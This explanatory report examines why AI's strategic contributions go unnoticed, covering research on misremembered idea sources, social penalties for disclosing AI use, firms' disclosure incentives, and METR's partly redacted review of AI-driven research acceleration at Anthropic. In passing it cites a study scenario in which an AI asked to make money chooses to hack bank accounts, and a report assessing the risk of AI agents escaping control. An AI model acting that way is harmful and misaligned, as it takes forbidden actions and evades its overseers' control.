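One freelance photographer's interview scored 90 for both ideation and authorship, although the photographer claimed to be driving the creative decisions most of the time. A client had asked for red tape and an embroidered heart on a picture of a dress, and AI tools in Photoshop produced them in 15 minutes instead of a couple of hours. The AI did most of the execution, but the client decided what to add and the photographer decided whether the result was good enough. Those kinds of choices matter most for strategy, and the AI made few of them here. Vintar and colleagues conclude that their results "weakly support" the view that creative professionals underestimate AI.

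People may also withhold credit from an AI even when they know exactly what it did. *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (He, Houde and Weisz, 2025) surveyed 155 employees of IBM, the researchers' own company. Each imagined writing something at work with help from either a colleague or an AI system, then rated how much authorship the partner deserved for various contributions, from −3 (the participant is the sole author) to +3 (the partner is). For writing half of the text, participants gave a colleague an average of −0.16 and an AI −0.67. For elaborating on existing ideas, the averages were −0.69 and −1.17.

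AI received no clear penalty for the contributions closest to strategic advice. For adding new ideas, a colleague scored −0.79 and an AI −1.03. For giving recommendations on request, a colleague scored −1.54 and an AI −1.64. Neither difference was statistically significant. But with about 77 people in each group, the survey could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 points or more, so a modest penalty for AI's ideas remains possible.

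On average, participants thought that a partner who gave advice when asked deserved an acknowledgement but not authorship, whether the partner was a human or an AI. An AI that gave advice unasked averaged −1.37 on the researchers' scale, just enough to count as a secondary author, but the difference between it and an AI that waited to be asked could be due to chance. An AI that supplies the strategy on request while a person does the writing is like a colleague who is thanked in the acknowledgements for good advice. But authorship is a matter of convention as well as fact. A manager could refuse to name an AI as co-author of her negotiating plan and still freely tell everyone that it thought of the rival quotation.

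### Taking credit for success

Self-serving attribution requires an outcome whose cause is uncertain. If a manager follows an AI's plan for buying jars and the price falls, she can credit her own judgement, the plan or the market, and the evidence seldom shows which was responsible. She tends to choose the explanation that makes her look capable. If the price rises, the same uncertainty lets her blame the AI or the market.

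*Blaming Luck, Claiming Skill* describes an experiment that isolates this pattern. Participants performed a hand-eye coordination task whose reward depended sometimes on their skill and sometimes on chance, and they had to work out which. They tended to credit successes to their ability and blame failures on chance, and this affected their next decisions. Luck was the only alternative to skill as an explanation in the experiment, whereas someone using AI can also attribute an outcome to the AI.

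Of the three processes, this one would do most to distort what the public hears. If users merely forget where their ideas came from, they will forget the AI's bad ideas as well as its good ones. But users who take credit for successes and blame the AI for failures will tell others about its bad advice and present its good advice as their own. Their accounts could then make an AI whose plans worked half the time seem like a poor strategist.

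Misplaced credit could also change what people think they can do. Kim, Yu and Yi (2026) propose in *The LLM Fallacy* that people who work with language models come to treat the output as evidence of their own independent competence. In their account, the back-and-forth of prompting first blurs who contributed what. The fluent text then looks like a skilled person's work, and users don't see the steps that produced it. Users also do less of the thinking themselves, so they have fewer chances to find out how well they would do alone.

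Kim and colleagues offer this as a concept, with hypotheses for others to test. They describe patterns from programming, hiring and other fields, but not as controlled evidence. If they are right, a user might not notice an AI's ability even after a long run of good results. A purchasing manager who won twenty negotiations in a row with its advice could sensibly rule out luck and conclude that she had become a better negotiator. She could test that belief by negotiating without the AI a few times, but she has little reason to try while she is winning.

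### When people credit the machine

Other experiments point the opposite way. *What to Blame?* (Coutts, Gerhards and Murad, 2024) examines how people learn about their own ability from results that also depend on someone else. A University of Portsmouth press release, *New study shows how we distort our beliefs about others for convenience* (2024), reports that 426 students took a quiz, received feedback on their team's performance, and judged both themselves and their partner. With a human partner, they gave good news more weight than bad. With a "virtual robot" partner, they weighed good and bad news about equally and ended up with more accurate beliefs about themselves. Murad suggested that overconfidence may be less of a problem when employees work with a robot or an AI tool.

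The robot was probably not much like an AI adviser, however. In their abstract, Coutts and colleagues describe replacing the teammate with a "random fundamental", which appears to mean a quantity set by chance. People may judge themselves more soberly when paired with a random number than with a system that has good ideas. With human partners, the students overrated their teammates as well as themselves, so they weren't simply taking credit that belonged to their partners. Those who overrated their teammates were then slow to swap them for possibly better ones.

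*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) found that people can give an AI generous credit when things go well. In the study, 746 people read about a driver whose car had an AI assistant that gave warnings by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. On a 200-point scale, they held an active assistant 86 points more responsible when the driver avoided a crash than when the crash happened. Their ratings of the driver barely changed with the outcome. When there was no crash, they held the assistant and the driver about equally responsible, even though they regarded the assistant as a tool.

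These readers had nothing to gain from the driver's reputation, and the story told them what the assistant had done, whereas the purchasing manager is judging her own success from an incomplete memory. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how a director who knows about the AI might divide the credit than of how the manager would. *Responsibility Attribution in Human Interactions with Everyday AI Systems* (Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso, 2025) compared people who imagined being involved with people who looked on, after both good and bad outcomes. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) summarises the result as a tendency to hold the AI more responsible, which counts against a general rule that people keep the credit for themselves.

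People also hold a human more responsible for a team's error when the human's teammate is an AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 participants about errors in bank lending, such as discrimination against applicants. Each story involved a team of two people or of one person and an AI, and left it unclear which member had caused the error. Participants assigned the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the teammate was an AI, even when they had to imagine being that human, which is the opposite of a self-serving bias. The paper attributes the effect to a belief that AI has little autonomy, so that a system that only carries out instructions seems less responsible than the person it works with.

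All of those stories were about harm, so they do not show how people would divide credit for a good plan. The same reasoning may apply to credit. If a manager thinks of the AI as a tool that follows her instructions, she has as much reason to take credit for its good plans as to take the blame for its bad ones, and vanity would give her another reason to take the credit. But Longin's readers also saw the drivers' assistant as a tool, and they gave it far more credit than blame. The effect on credit could therefore be larger than the effect Nyilasy and colleagues found on blame, or there could be no effect.

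Carro and Lagnado found that people can also blame the AI more than the user. In one of their stories, a user asks an AI to make money and it chooses to hack bank accounts. Participants rated the AI's causal role at 80 out of 100 and the user's at 42. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants in a later experiment rated the AI at 62 and the user at 82. Unlike the lending stories, these stories made clear who had chosen the method. The results may mean that people hold an AI responsible for its choices when they can see which choices it made, and otherwise hold the human responsible. The stories also differ in other ways, so confirming this would require an experiment that varies only how clear it is who chose the method.

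Users sometimes give an AI credit it has not earned. In 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers working on their own open-source projects. METR randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to either allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to make them about 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with it.

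METR has since revised its view of the tools, though the trial is still evidence that users misjudge them. In February 2026, METR judged that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier. It could not say reliably by how much, because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI and so stayed out of the follow-up or held tasks back. The original finding was about time rather than ideas, and a developer can overestimate the hours an AI saved her and still believe that she designed the program entirely herself. But it does show that users can badly overestimate what AI contributed, which is a reason to doubt enthusiastic reports as well as a lack of reports.

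### From brainstorming to strategy

None of these experiments tested advice on how to deal with an opponent. In the closest one, Parakh and colleagues (2026) had people play a game in which they made a series of decisions alongside several AI agents and saw the outcome only at the end. Players often failed to identify which decisions had led to a poor result. A months-long negotiation poses the same difficulty, but the finding is about which decision mattered, not who thought of it.

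Users could forget an AI's contribution more easily when it gives strategic advice than when it helps them brainstorm about ocean plastic. The purchasing manager may look back after six months instead of one week. By then she will have discussed the plan with colleagues, revised it after the glassworks replied, and explained it in meetings in her own words. Each retelling adds to what she remembers producing. Zindulka and colleagues also studied people who had no stake in the ideas, whereas a manager's bonus may depend on hers.

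Other differences could help her remember. An expert knows her own habits, and several of Zindulka's participants found it easier to identify the source on topics they knew well. A few took very creative or highly technical ideas as a sign that AI had been involved. A manager who has bought jars for twenty years might remember for a long time that an AI suggested something she would never have considered. She would be less likely to remember its role in a sensible plan she could have thought of herself. If so, users would forget signs of modest strategic ability first, and those are the signs they would need to report for everyday use to give early warning.

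If an agent negotiated by itself, the manager would have little effort of her own to over-weight. When the AI had produced both the idea and the sentence in the memory experiment, people correctly attributed 79% of the ideas. However, they recognised only about 88% of these solutions, compared with about 98% of those they had produced alone. Zindulka and colleagues expect memory to get worse still when an AI makes the decisions itself, but they have not tested this, as the person always had the final say in their experiment.

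The evidence suggests that people who take a short idea from an AI and develop it themselves often misremember whose idea it was, and there is no obvious reason negotiation would be different. How often this happens with real strategic advice is unknown, and the 62% found in the laboratory is not an estimate of that rate.

### Keeping a record of who contributed what

Software can record AI contributions that users may later forget. Zindulka and colleagues point to HaLLMark, a writing tool that keeps a history of a writer's prompts and the AI's contributions. They argue that rules on disclosing AI use cannot rely on people's memory and may need automatic records. They also suggest revision histories that show which passages came from a person, which came from an AI, and where the underlying ideas originated. iA Writer, a text editor mentioned by He and colleagues, shows AI-generated text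 in a different style.

A record of this kind would work well when the user has simply forgotten where an idea came from. If the manager opened the conversation from January, she would find the AI's dated suggestion of a second glassworks. Many chatbots already keep such conversations. But she would have to look, and someone confident that the idea was hers has no reason to. Zindulka and colleagues deliberately withheld chat histories from their participants, so their experiment can't show how many people would have checked or how much checking would have helped.

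Records track text better than they track ideas. Suppose the manager reads the AI's suggestion, closes the window and types an email to the second glassworks three weeks later. A tool that marks pasted text will label every word of that email as human. Records can also give the AI too much credit. If she had been considering a rival quotation for days before the AI suggested it, the record will contain the AI's sentence but not her earlier thoughts. Zindulka and colleagues accept that any account of where ideas came from will be incomplete.

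Even a complete record would not show how much the AI contributed. It could show that the AI proposed the second glassworks on 12 January, but not whether the manager would have thought of it by February. She could get some evidence by writing down her own plan before she consults the AI and keeping it with the conversation. If her plan already included a rival quotation, the AI added little on that point. If she had planned to open by demanding 5% off, the difference between her plan and the AI's suggestion is the best available sign of what the AI contributed, though she might have improved the plan on her own.

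## Why people hide AI help from others

Suppose the purchasing manager remembers that the rival quotation was the AI's idea. Her director congratulates her on the 4% saving and asks how she did it. Crediting the AI would mean giving away some of the praise, and it might make her look less able than he thought. She can instead describe the plan without mentioning the AI, and he will assume the idea was hers without her having lied.

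### What it costs to admit using AI

Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, tested whether people are right to worry that others will judge them for using AI. According to PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*, Reif took up the question after employees at several organisations told her that they hesitated to use AI because of the social dynamics around it rather than its output. In four experiments with 4,439 people, participants expected others to see them as less competent and less motivated if they used AI at work, and others did judge AI users that way.

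In Reif, Larrick and Soll's *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), evaluators rated AI users as lazier and less competent than people who got help from other sources, so the penalty was not simply for needing help. In a hiring task with money at stake, participants who did not use AI themselves hired AI users less often.

The penalty applies even when the work is no worse. In *The hidden penalty of using AI at work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), reviewers who saw identical code rated an engineer's competence 9% lower when they believed AI had helped. In spring 2026, the software company Atlassian showed 961 American knowledge workers the same email summarising a business proposal, with a note on how a colleague had written it (*New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*). When the note mentioned AI, they were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend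 the colleague for a high-visibility project. Colleagues who said they had used AI to support the team and client did better than those who said they had used it to save time (51% against 43%), but both did much worse than colleagues who didn't mention AI.

Disclosing AI use also reduces trust. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when they disclosed using AI, and students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that AI had helped with grading, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Even people who often used AI reacted this way.

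The manager does have one reason to be honest. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, Schilke and Reimann warn that people lose even more trust if someone else exposes them later. Suppose she would lose D by telling her director, counting the credit she gives up, and a larger amount, E, if she were exposed. If the chance of exposure is q, her expected loss from silence is qE, so she does better to keep quiet whenever q is below D/E. If E is twice D, she does better to keep quiet if she thinks the chance of exposure is below one half.

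Her real chance of exposure is probably much lower, because she read the plan on a screen and carried it out by phone. Employers often have no evidence when staff use ChatGPT on their own phones, as employment lawyer Ailie Murray points out in Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026).

### Paying to punish AI users

Giving someone a low rating is free. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, tested whether people would spend their own money to punish someone for using AI.

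In the first phase, 143 people in Britain counted emojis, such as frogs scattered among broccoli, in five picture grids. They earned 20p for each correct answer on top of a fixed fee. All but four could press a button to see an answer from Google's Gemini model, and the researchers used only grids that Gemini had counted correctly. The researchers recorded how often 89 participants pressed the button. Another 50 reported their own use and could have lied about it.

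In the second phase, 491 people each received 40p, which they could keep or spend on destroying the bonuses of first-phase participants who had answered everything correctly. Each penny spent destroyed 5p, so 20p would destroy a £1 bonus, and the spender gained nothing from it. Everyone made 13 decisions, and one, picked at random, took effect. One decision was about a person without access to AI. The others covered every level of AI use from zero to five tasks, once with observed use and once with self-reported use.

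| Tasks done with AI | Average share of bonus destroyed, observed use | Average share of bonus destroyed, self-reported use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

People without access to AI also lost 9.8% of their bonus, so some participants destroyed money for reasons unrelated to AI. Punishment rose above that level with every extra task done with AI. Participants gave up an average of about 7p of their own 40p to punish someone who had relied on AI throughout. Responses varied widely, and half of the participants destroyed no more than a fifth of that person's bonus.

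People who reported using no AI lost about 2p more of a £1 bonus than people whom the researchers had observed not using it. Niszczota and Grützner think participants suspected some of these reports were false. They describe a double bind, in which AI users face punishment and honest non-users face disbelief. But the punishment for admitting heavy use was much larger than the loss from disbelief. A person who had used AI on all five tasks lost about 21p more by admitting it than by claiming to have used none. Heavy users who admitted their use lost 3.5p less than those whose use the researchers had observed, but that helps only people who expect others to find out anyway.

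The results also suggest that people lose less by admitting to only some of their AI use. Someone who used AI on all five tasks but admitted to one would lose about 15% of the bonus instead of 32%. The manager could similarly tell her director, truthfully, that AI helped with the emails, and he would learn nothing about its skill at planning.

The penalty may be larger or smaller in her case. Counting emojis takes effort but hardly any judgement, so a person who uses AI for it has done almost none of the work. Niszczota and Grützner accept that people may react differently to AI help with strategic tasks. They also didn't let the self-reporting group stay silent, as most people who hide AI use would. Regular users of language models increased their punishment less steeply as AI use rose, so the penalty could shrink as more people use AI regularly.

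### How many people conceal AI use

Many workers hide their use of AI, though surveys disagree about how many. In a 2026 survey of 2,037 working American adults by the software company WalkMe, 32.5% admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own, down from 48.7% a year earlier (Lichtenberg, *Workers are lying less about AI*, 2026). In the University of Melbourne and KPMG's global survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), 57% of employees said they had presented AI content as their own, avoided revealing their use of AI, or otherwise used it without being open about it. That figure appears to include people who did so only rarely, so it does not mean that 57% of AI's contributions stay hidden.

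Yet in a separate survey of 1,006 American knowledge workers, Atlassian found that nearly 80% were open about their AI use with managers and peers. Both kinds of result could be right, because people can be open about using AI in general without saying that a particular idea came from it. The manager could tell the office that she uses AI every day and still let her director believe the second glassworks was her idea.

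Some workers may also hide their AI use because it breaks their employer's rules. In a Deloitte survey of 25,000 people in the UK, almost one in ten workers had used an AI tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of, Claims Journal reports. Udinmwen (2026), in *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly*, reports that two-thirds of office workers secretly use banned tools. These estimates are too far apart for either to be a reliable guide to how much use goes unseen. But anyone who breaks such a rule cannot praise the AI's plan without admitting to having used it. Gloucestershire Police dismissed a member of staff for using AI against the force's rules.

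People who hide AI use from their bosses may hide it from researchers too. The University of Melbourne and KPMG warn that their survey may understate the problem, even though it was anonymous, because people like to look good. If one in five people who concealed AI use denied it in the survey, a reported 57% would mean a true figure of about 71%. The fall in WalkMe's figures is also hard to interpret, because workers may have become more honest with their colleagues, become less honest in surveys, or stopped thinking of AI text as somebody else's work.

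Anthropic (2025) had an AI interview 1,250 professionals, including the creative workers whose accounts Vintar and colleagues later analysed. In the general sample of 1,000, 69% mentioned the stigma of using AI at work. Among the 125 creative workers, 70% described trying to manage their peers' judgement. People who mention stigma aren't necessarily hiding anything, but one fact-checker described keeping quiet when a colleague said they hated AI, and added, "I don't tell anyone my process".

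The interviewees may also have played down AI's role to the interviewer. Sixty-five percent described AI as mainly working with them rather than doing tasks for them, but only 47% of tasks fitted that description in Anthropic's analysis of conversations with its model Claude. Anthropic notes that the two groups may have differed, and that people may rework the AI's output after a conversation ends.

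### Do advisers and negotiators have more to lose?

Clients pay lawyers, consultants and negotiators for their judgement. If an adviser admits that an AI supplied the judgement, the client may question the fee. Employees can have a similar worry, and 63% of respondents in Deloitte's survey feared their manager might think AI could do their job. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), one respondent worried about seeming "as if I don't think for myself", and some people would disclose AI use to colleagues but not to clients.

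People who do strategic work, then, plausibly lose most by disclosing AI help, but this is an inference. The closest test is *Hidden Generative AI Use in Consulting* (Mizrak, Mert and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 564 consulting and professional-service employees in Türkiye. Respondents who feared that AI use would make them look less competent reported hiding it more. That fear, and anxiety about disclosure, predicted concealment better than seven other factors, including unclear company policies and inadequate official tools.

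However, these links between fear and concealment were no stronger among 389 people in advisory roles than among 152 in IT and human resources. Advisers could still hide more AI use overall, because this comparison covers the strength of the links rather than the amount of concealment. The survey also can't show that fear causes concealment. Hiding AI use may make people more anxious about discovery, and the researchers found that this explanation fitted their data too.

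Other findings suggest that an experienced negotiator might lose relatively little. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelancers, cites evidence that people penalise novices more heavily than established professionals for apparent AI use. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that people judged others harshly for using AI to write personal messages, but much less harshly for using it on practical tasks such as writing code. A plan for dealing with a glassworks is practical, but it also depends on the kind of judgement the manager is known for.

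An experiment could settle the question by showing directors the same negotiation and the same 4% saving, but telling one group that AI drafted the manager's emails, another that it devised the plan, and a third nothing about AI. If the second group thought least of the manager, that would show that using AI to plan carries a larger penalty than using it to draft.

Even without a larger penalty, people who don't mention AI help can completely hide the AI's strategic ability. An interviewee in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) had assumed that a colleague produced "all these high-level reports" without AI. People who see good work and hear nothing about AI will usually credit the person who hands it in.

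### When employers reward AI use

In Atlassian's experiment, the laziness penalty almost disappeared among participants who said their companies celebrated AI use. These participants even rated AI users as more efficient than colleagues who did not mention AI. Atlassian concludes that culture is the fix, but it did not assign people to cultures at random, and people who already liked AI may have been more likely to join companies that celebrate it.

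The pressure can also make reports less accurate. Hale (2026) reports in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* that workers feel pushed to show off their AI use even when it slows them down, and that some lie about how much it has helped. In WalkMe's survey, 28.3% admitted pretending to know about AI in a meeting. Some people also hide that they don't use AI, and 26% in Omni Calculator's *1 in 4 Workers Secretly Avoid AI at Work (2026 Survey)* (2026) had avoided or refused it without telling their manager or team. Failures can go unreported too. A lecturer in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* would not share a failed AI experiment with colleagues "in love with AI".

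There is little evidence on what employers ask their staff to report about AI use. If they ask only how often people use AI or how many hours it saves, they won't learn whether it chose a strategy or only corrected spelling. A worker who gets unusually good results may boast about using AI but keep the details to herself. *Are your co-workers hiding their AI skills from you* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that people keep their prompting methods private to protect their edge. An employer would learn more by asking each worker to describe one decision that the AI changed and what she would have done otherwise.

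Exaggeration also makes true reports harder to believe. Suppose AI gives one employee in twenty an outstanding plan, and all of those employees say so. If one in five of the others makes the same claim to please the boss, only about 21% of the claims are true. If half of the employees with outstanding plans keep quiet to protect their reputations, the share falls to about 12%. A director would need to see the conversations, or another record of what the AI proposed, to know which claims to believe.

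## When firms publish what their AI achieved and when they stay silent

Suppose the purchasing manager does tell her director that the AI planned the jar negotiation. The sauce company could publish a case study, say nothing, or announce the 4% saving without explaining how it was achieved. Economists have modelled this kind of choice since the early 1980s, usually for a firm that knows more than its investors.

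### Why silence can look like bad news

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that investors can sometimes get a firm to reveal what it knows by assuming the worst. Suppose each firm in an industry has an AI strategy worth v, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each firm knows its own v, but investors don't. Publishing is free, investors can check whatever a firm publishes, and each firm wants investors to value it as highly as possible.

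If every firm stayed silent, investors would value each one at the average, 0.5. Any firm above 0.5 would then do better by publishing. Once they had, investors would know that the silent firms lay between 0 and 0.5, and would value them at 0.25. Firms above 0.25 would publish next, and so on until only the worst stayed silent. Economists call this unravelling. If it applied to AI strategy, the public could assume that a silent company's AI had achieved nothing.

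Robert Verrecchia explained in 1983 why real firms keep some good news to themselves. He added a cost of disclosure, which economists often interpret as a proprietary cost, the loss a firm suffers when rivals learn the information. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* similarly defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure lowers the present value of a firm's cash flows.

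Suppose publishing costs a fixed amount c, so a firm that publishes is worth v − c. If all firms below some threshold t stay silent, investors value them at t/2. A firm exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

If the fixed cost c is 0.1, firms publish when v is above 0.2. If c is 0.3, they publish only when v is above 0.6, and once c reaches 0.5, nobody publishes. At any lower cost, firms with the best strategies still publish, so the cost hides only the weaker ones.

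Ronald Dye reached a similar result in 1985 without any disclosure cost. He assumed that some firms have nothing to disclose and that investors cannot tell which ones. Suppose one firm in four doesn't know what its AI strategy is worth. A firm that knows its strategy is poor can then stay silent and pass for one of these. In the example, informed firms publish only when v is above 1/3. Half of the silent firms are then uninformed, with an average value of 1/2, and half are informed, with an average of 1/6, so investors value a silent firm's strategy at 1/3.

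Many companies that use AI are probably uninformed in this way, since it can take hundreds of scored negotiations to detect a modest improvement. An outsider therefore can't infer much from one company's silence. But in Dye's model, any firm that knows it has an excellent strategy still publishes it.

### Strategies that lose their worth once known

A fixed cost poorly describes the harm from copying, because a firm loses little if a rival copies a weak strategy but may lose a lot if the rival copies a brilliant one. In *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined*, Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor (2020) likewise let the cost of disclosure grow with the information gap between managers and investors.

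Suppose that publishing destroys a share k of the strategy's value, so a firm that publishes keeps (1 − k)v. A firm at threshold t compares (1 − k)t with the t/2 it gets by staying silent. If k is below one half, publishing is better at every threshold, so the threshold falls to zero and every firm publishes. If k is above one half, silence is better at every threshold, so the threshold rises until no firm publishes. Investors then value every firm at 0.5, and even the best firm would be worth only 1 − k, which is less than 0.5, if it published.

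| What publishing costs the firm | Which firms publish | Investors' valuation of a silent firm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All but the worst | 0 |
| Nothing, but one firm in four doesn't know its v | Informed firms above 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A fixed 0.1 | Firms above 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A fixed 0.3 | Firms above 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 40% of v | All but the worst | 0 |
| 60% of v | None | 0.5 |

The example has a second solution when k is above one half. If investors treated every silent firm as worthless, all firms would publish. But this solution is unstable. If a few of the weakest firms stayed silent together, investors would value each at the group's average, which is more than the best of them could keep by publishing. Slightly better firms would then join them, until no firm published.

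Real industries contain strategies of both kinds. Suppose half of the firms have strategies that lose 10% of their value when published, the other half have strategies that lose 80%, and investors can't tell which firm has which. By the same method, firms with the first kind publish when v is above about 0.46, and firms with the second kind never publish. Half of the best strategies therefore stay secret, and anyone who learns about AI from company announcements sees only strategies that keep most of their value when published.

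A negotiating plan often loses value once the other side knows about it. If a sauce company reveals that it always gets a rival quote before discussing price with a glassworks, the glassworks will expect one next time and prepare for it. By contrast, an AI that sorts invoices faster saves the company the same number of hours no matter who knows about it.

The example also assumes that firms care only about what investors think of them today, but the sauce company might belong to a family that never intends to sell it. If a firm gives weight w to investors' opinion and the remaining weight to what its strategy will earn, the dividing line for k falls from one half to w/2. A family firm with a w of 0.2 would keep quiet if publishing destroyed more than a tenth of the strategy's value.

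Managers' own interests can also affect what firms disclose. In *Voluntary Disclosures, Corporate Control, and Investment*, Kumar, Langberg and Sivaramakrishnan (2012) model managers who have a long-term stake in their firm and face a possible takeover. In the model, these managers disclose only extremely good and extremely bad news. If firms using AI behaved the same way, they would not publish the modest successes that could give early warning.

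Some of the best performers stay silent about their results. *Silence is Safest* (2018) cites research finding that top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. It also cites evidence that the highest-rated restaurants do not disclose their hygiene ratings. Fear of helping competitors is an unlikely explanation for the restaurants' silence, because a hygiene rating reveals nothing a competitor could copy. Perhaps a famous restaurant's customers already assume that its kitchen is clean, and displaying a certificate would only suggest a reason to doubt it.

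The example also makes two assumptions that matter for AI: a firm cannot exaggerate, and it must reveal either everything or nothing. Some real firms exaggerate and reveal only part of what they know.

### Trading, pricing and procurement

Finance gives a rough estimate of k. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) examined 97 patterns that academics had found in share prices. Between the end of the original data and publication, investors who traded on such a pattern earned 26% less than in the original data, which suggests that some of the original profit was luck. After publication, they earned 58% less than in the original data. If the patterns were really worth 74% of the original profit and fell to 42%, publication destroyed about 43% of their value.

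That is close to the dividing line of one half. But academics build careers on publishing, so unlike a trading firm, they had a reason to reveal these patterns. The patterns that traders keep to themselves may be more fragile, or the traders may just have nothing to gain from a journal article.

The Medallion fund, which the American firm Renaissance Technologies runs with mathematical models, is the best-known example of a fund that guards its trading methods. In *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the journalist Gregory Zuckerman estimates that it earned an average of 66% a year before fees between 1988 and 2018. Outsiders know roughly how well the fund did but very little about how it trades. It mainly manages money for the firm's own staff, so it has little need to impress outside investors.

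Petrol stations in Germany disclosed just as little about automated pricing. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened after stations adopted price-setting software. They had no record of which stations had adopted it or when, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in a station's pricing, such as how often its prices changed. Where two or three stations competed, profit margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. The researchers could detect this because German stations must report their prices to a public database, but no such database exists for jar contracts.

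Firms do publish some procurement successes. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, 2022), written partly by Walmart managers, describes a pilot in which a chatbot from the company Pactum negotiated with 89 suppliers. It reached agreement with 64% of them, saving an average of 1.5% and winning more time to pay. Walmart had previously lacked the staff to negotiate individually with many of its smaller suppliers.

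Walmart probably had little to lose by publishing. A rival that automated its own small contracts would not reduce Walmart's savings, and no supplier could work out from an average what terms Walmart would have accepted. The sauce company has more to lose because it has only one glassworks, which would recognise itself in the case study.

These examples are too few to estimate what share of successes stay secret. Companies that guard a method have little reason to tell a researcher about it, so the available cases come mostly from public data, journalists and the companies with the least to hide.

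### What Anthropic let METR publish

Anthropic let METR, which ran the trial of software developers' speed, investigate how much AI accelerates the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models for the work. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

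METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is a combined benchmark score that had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

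Readers can check only part of the case for these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential details that could help rival developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

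The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), it also included the reasons for attributing the continued acceleration mostly to AI. Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The public therefore knows METR's conclusion about AI's role but not the reasoning behind it.

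Anthropic's reason fits the theory of proprietary cost well. A rival cannot do much with the news that Anthropic is improving twice as fast, but it could use a description of which research methods worked and where the remaining bottlenecks are. Redaction mattered less in an earlier exercise on a different subject, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no additional redacted information had been important to its conclusions.

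Outsiders can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or something embarrassing. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to combine it. The full version might therefore leave a reader less sure of the conclusion. METR has also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

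Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. Pip White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White called the material highly commercially sensitive and accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Commercial sensitivity is a much weaker reason to refuse that request, because a confidential copy would help rivals only if someone leaked it.

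### Two versions of the August risk report

METR could also compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) summarised the public version as finding that AI significantly sped up the company's research but did not yet double its speed.

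The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but the company also wrote, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

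A factor of two matters because, as Cotra explains, Anthropic's safety policy treats progress as dramatically accelerated when the company sees, or expects to see, capabilities improving twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

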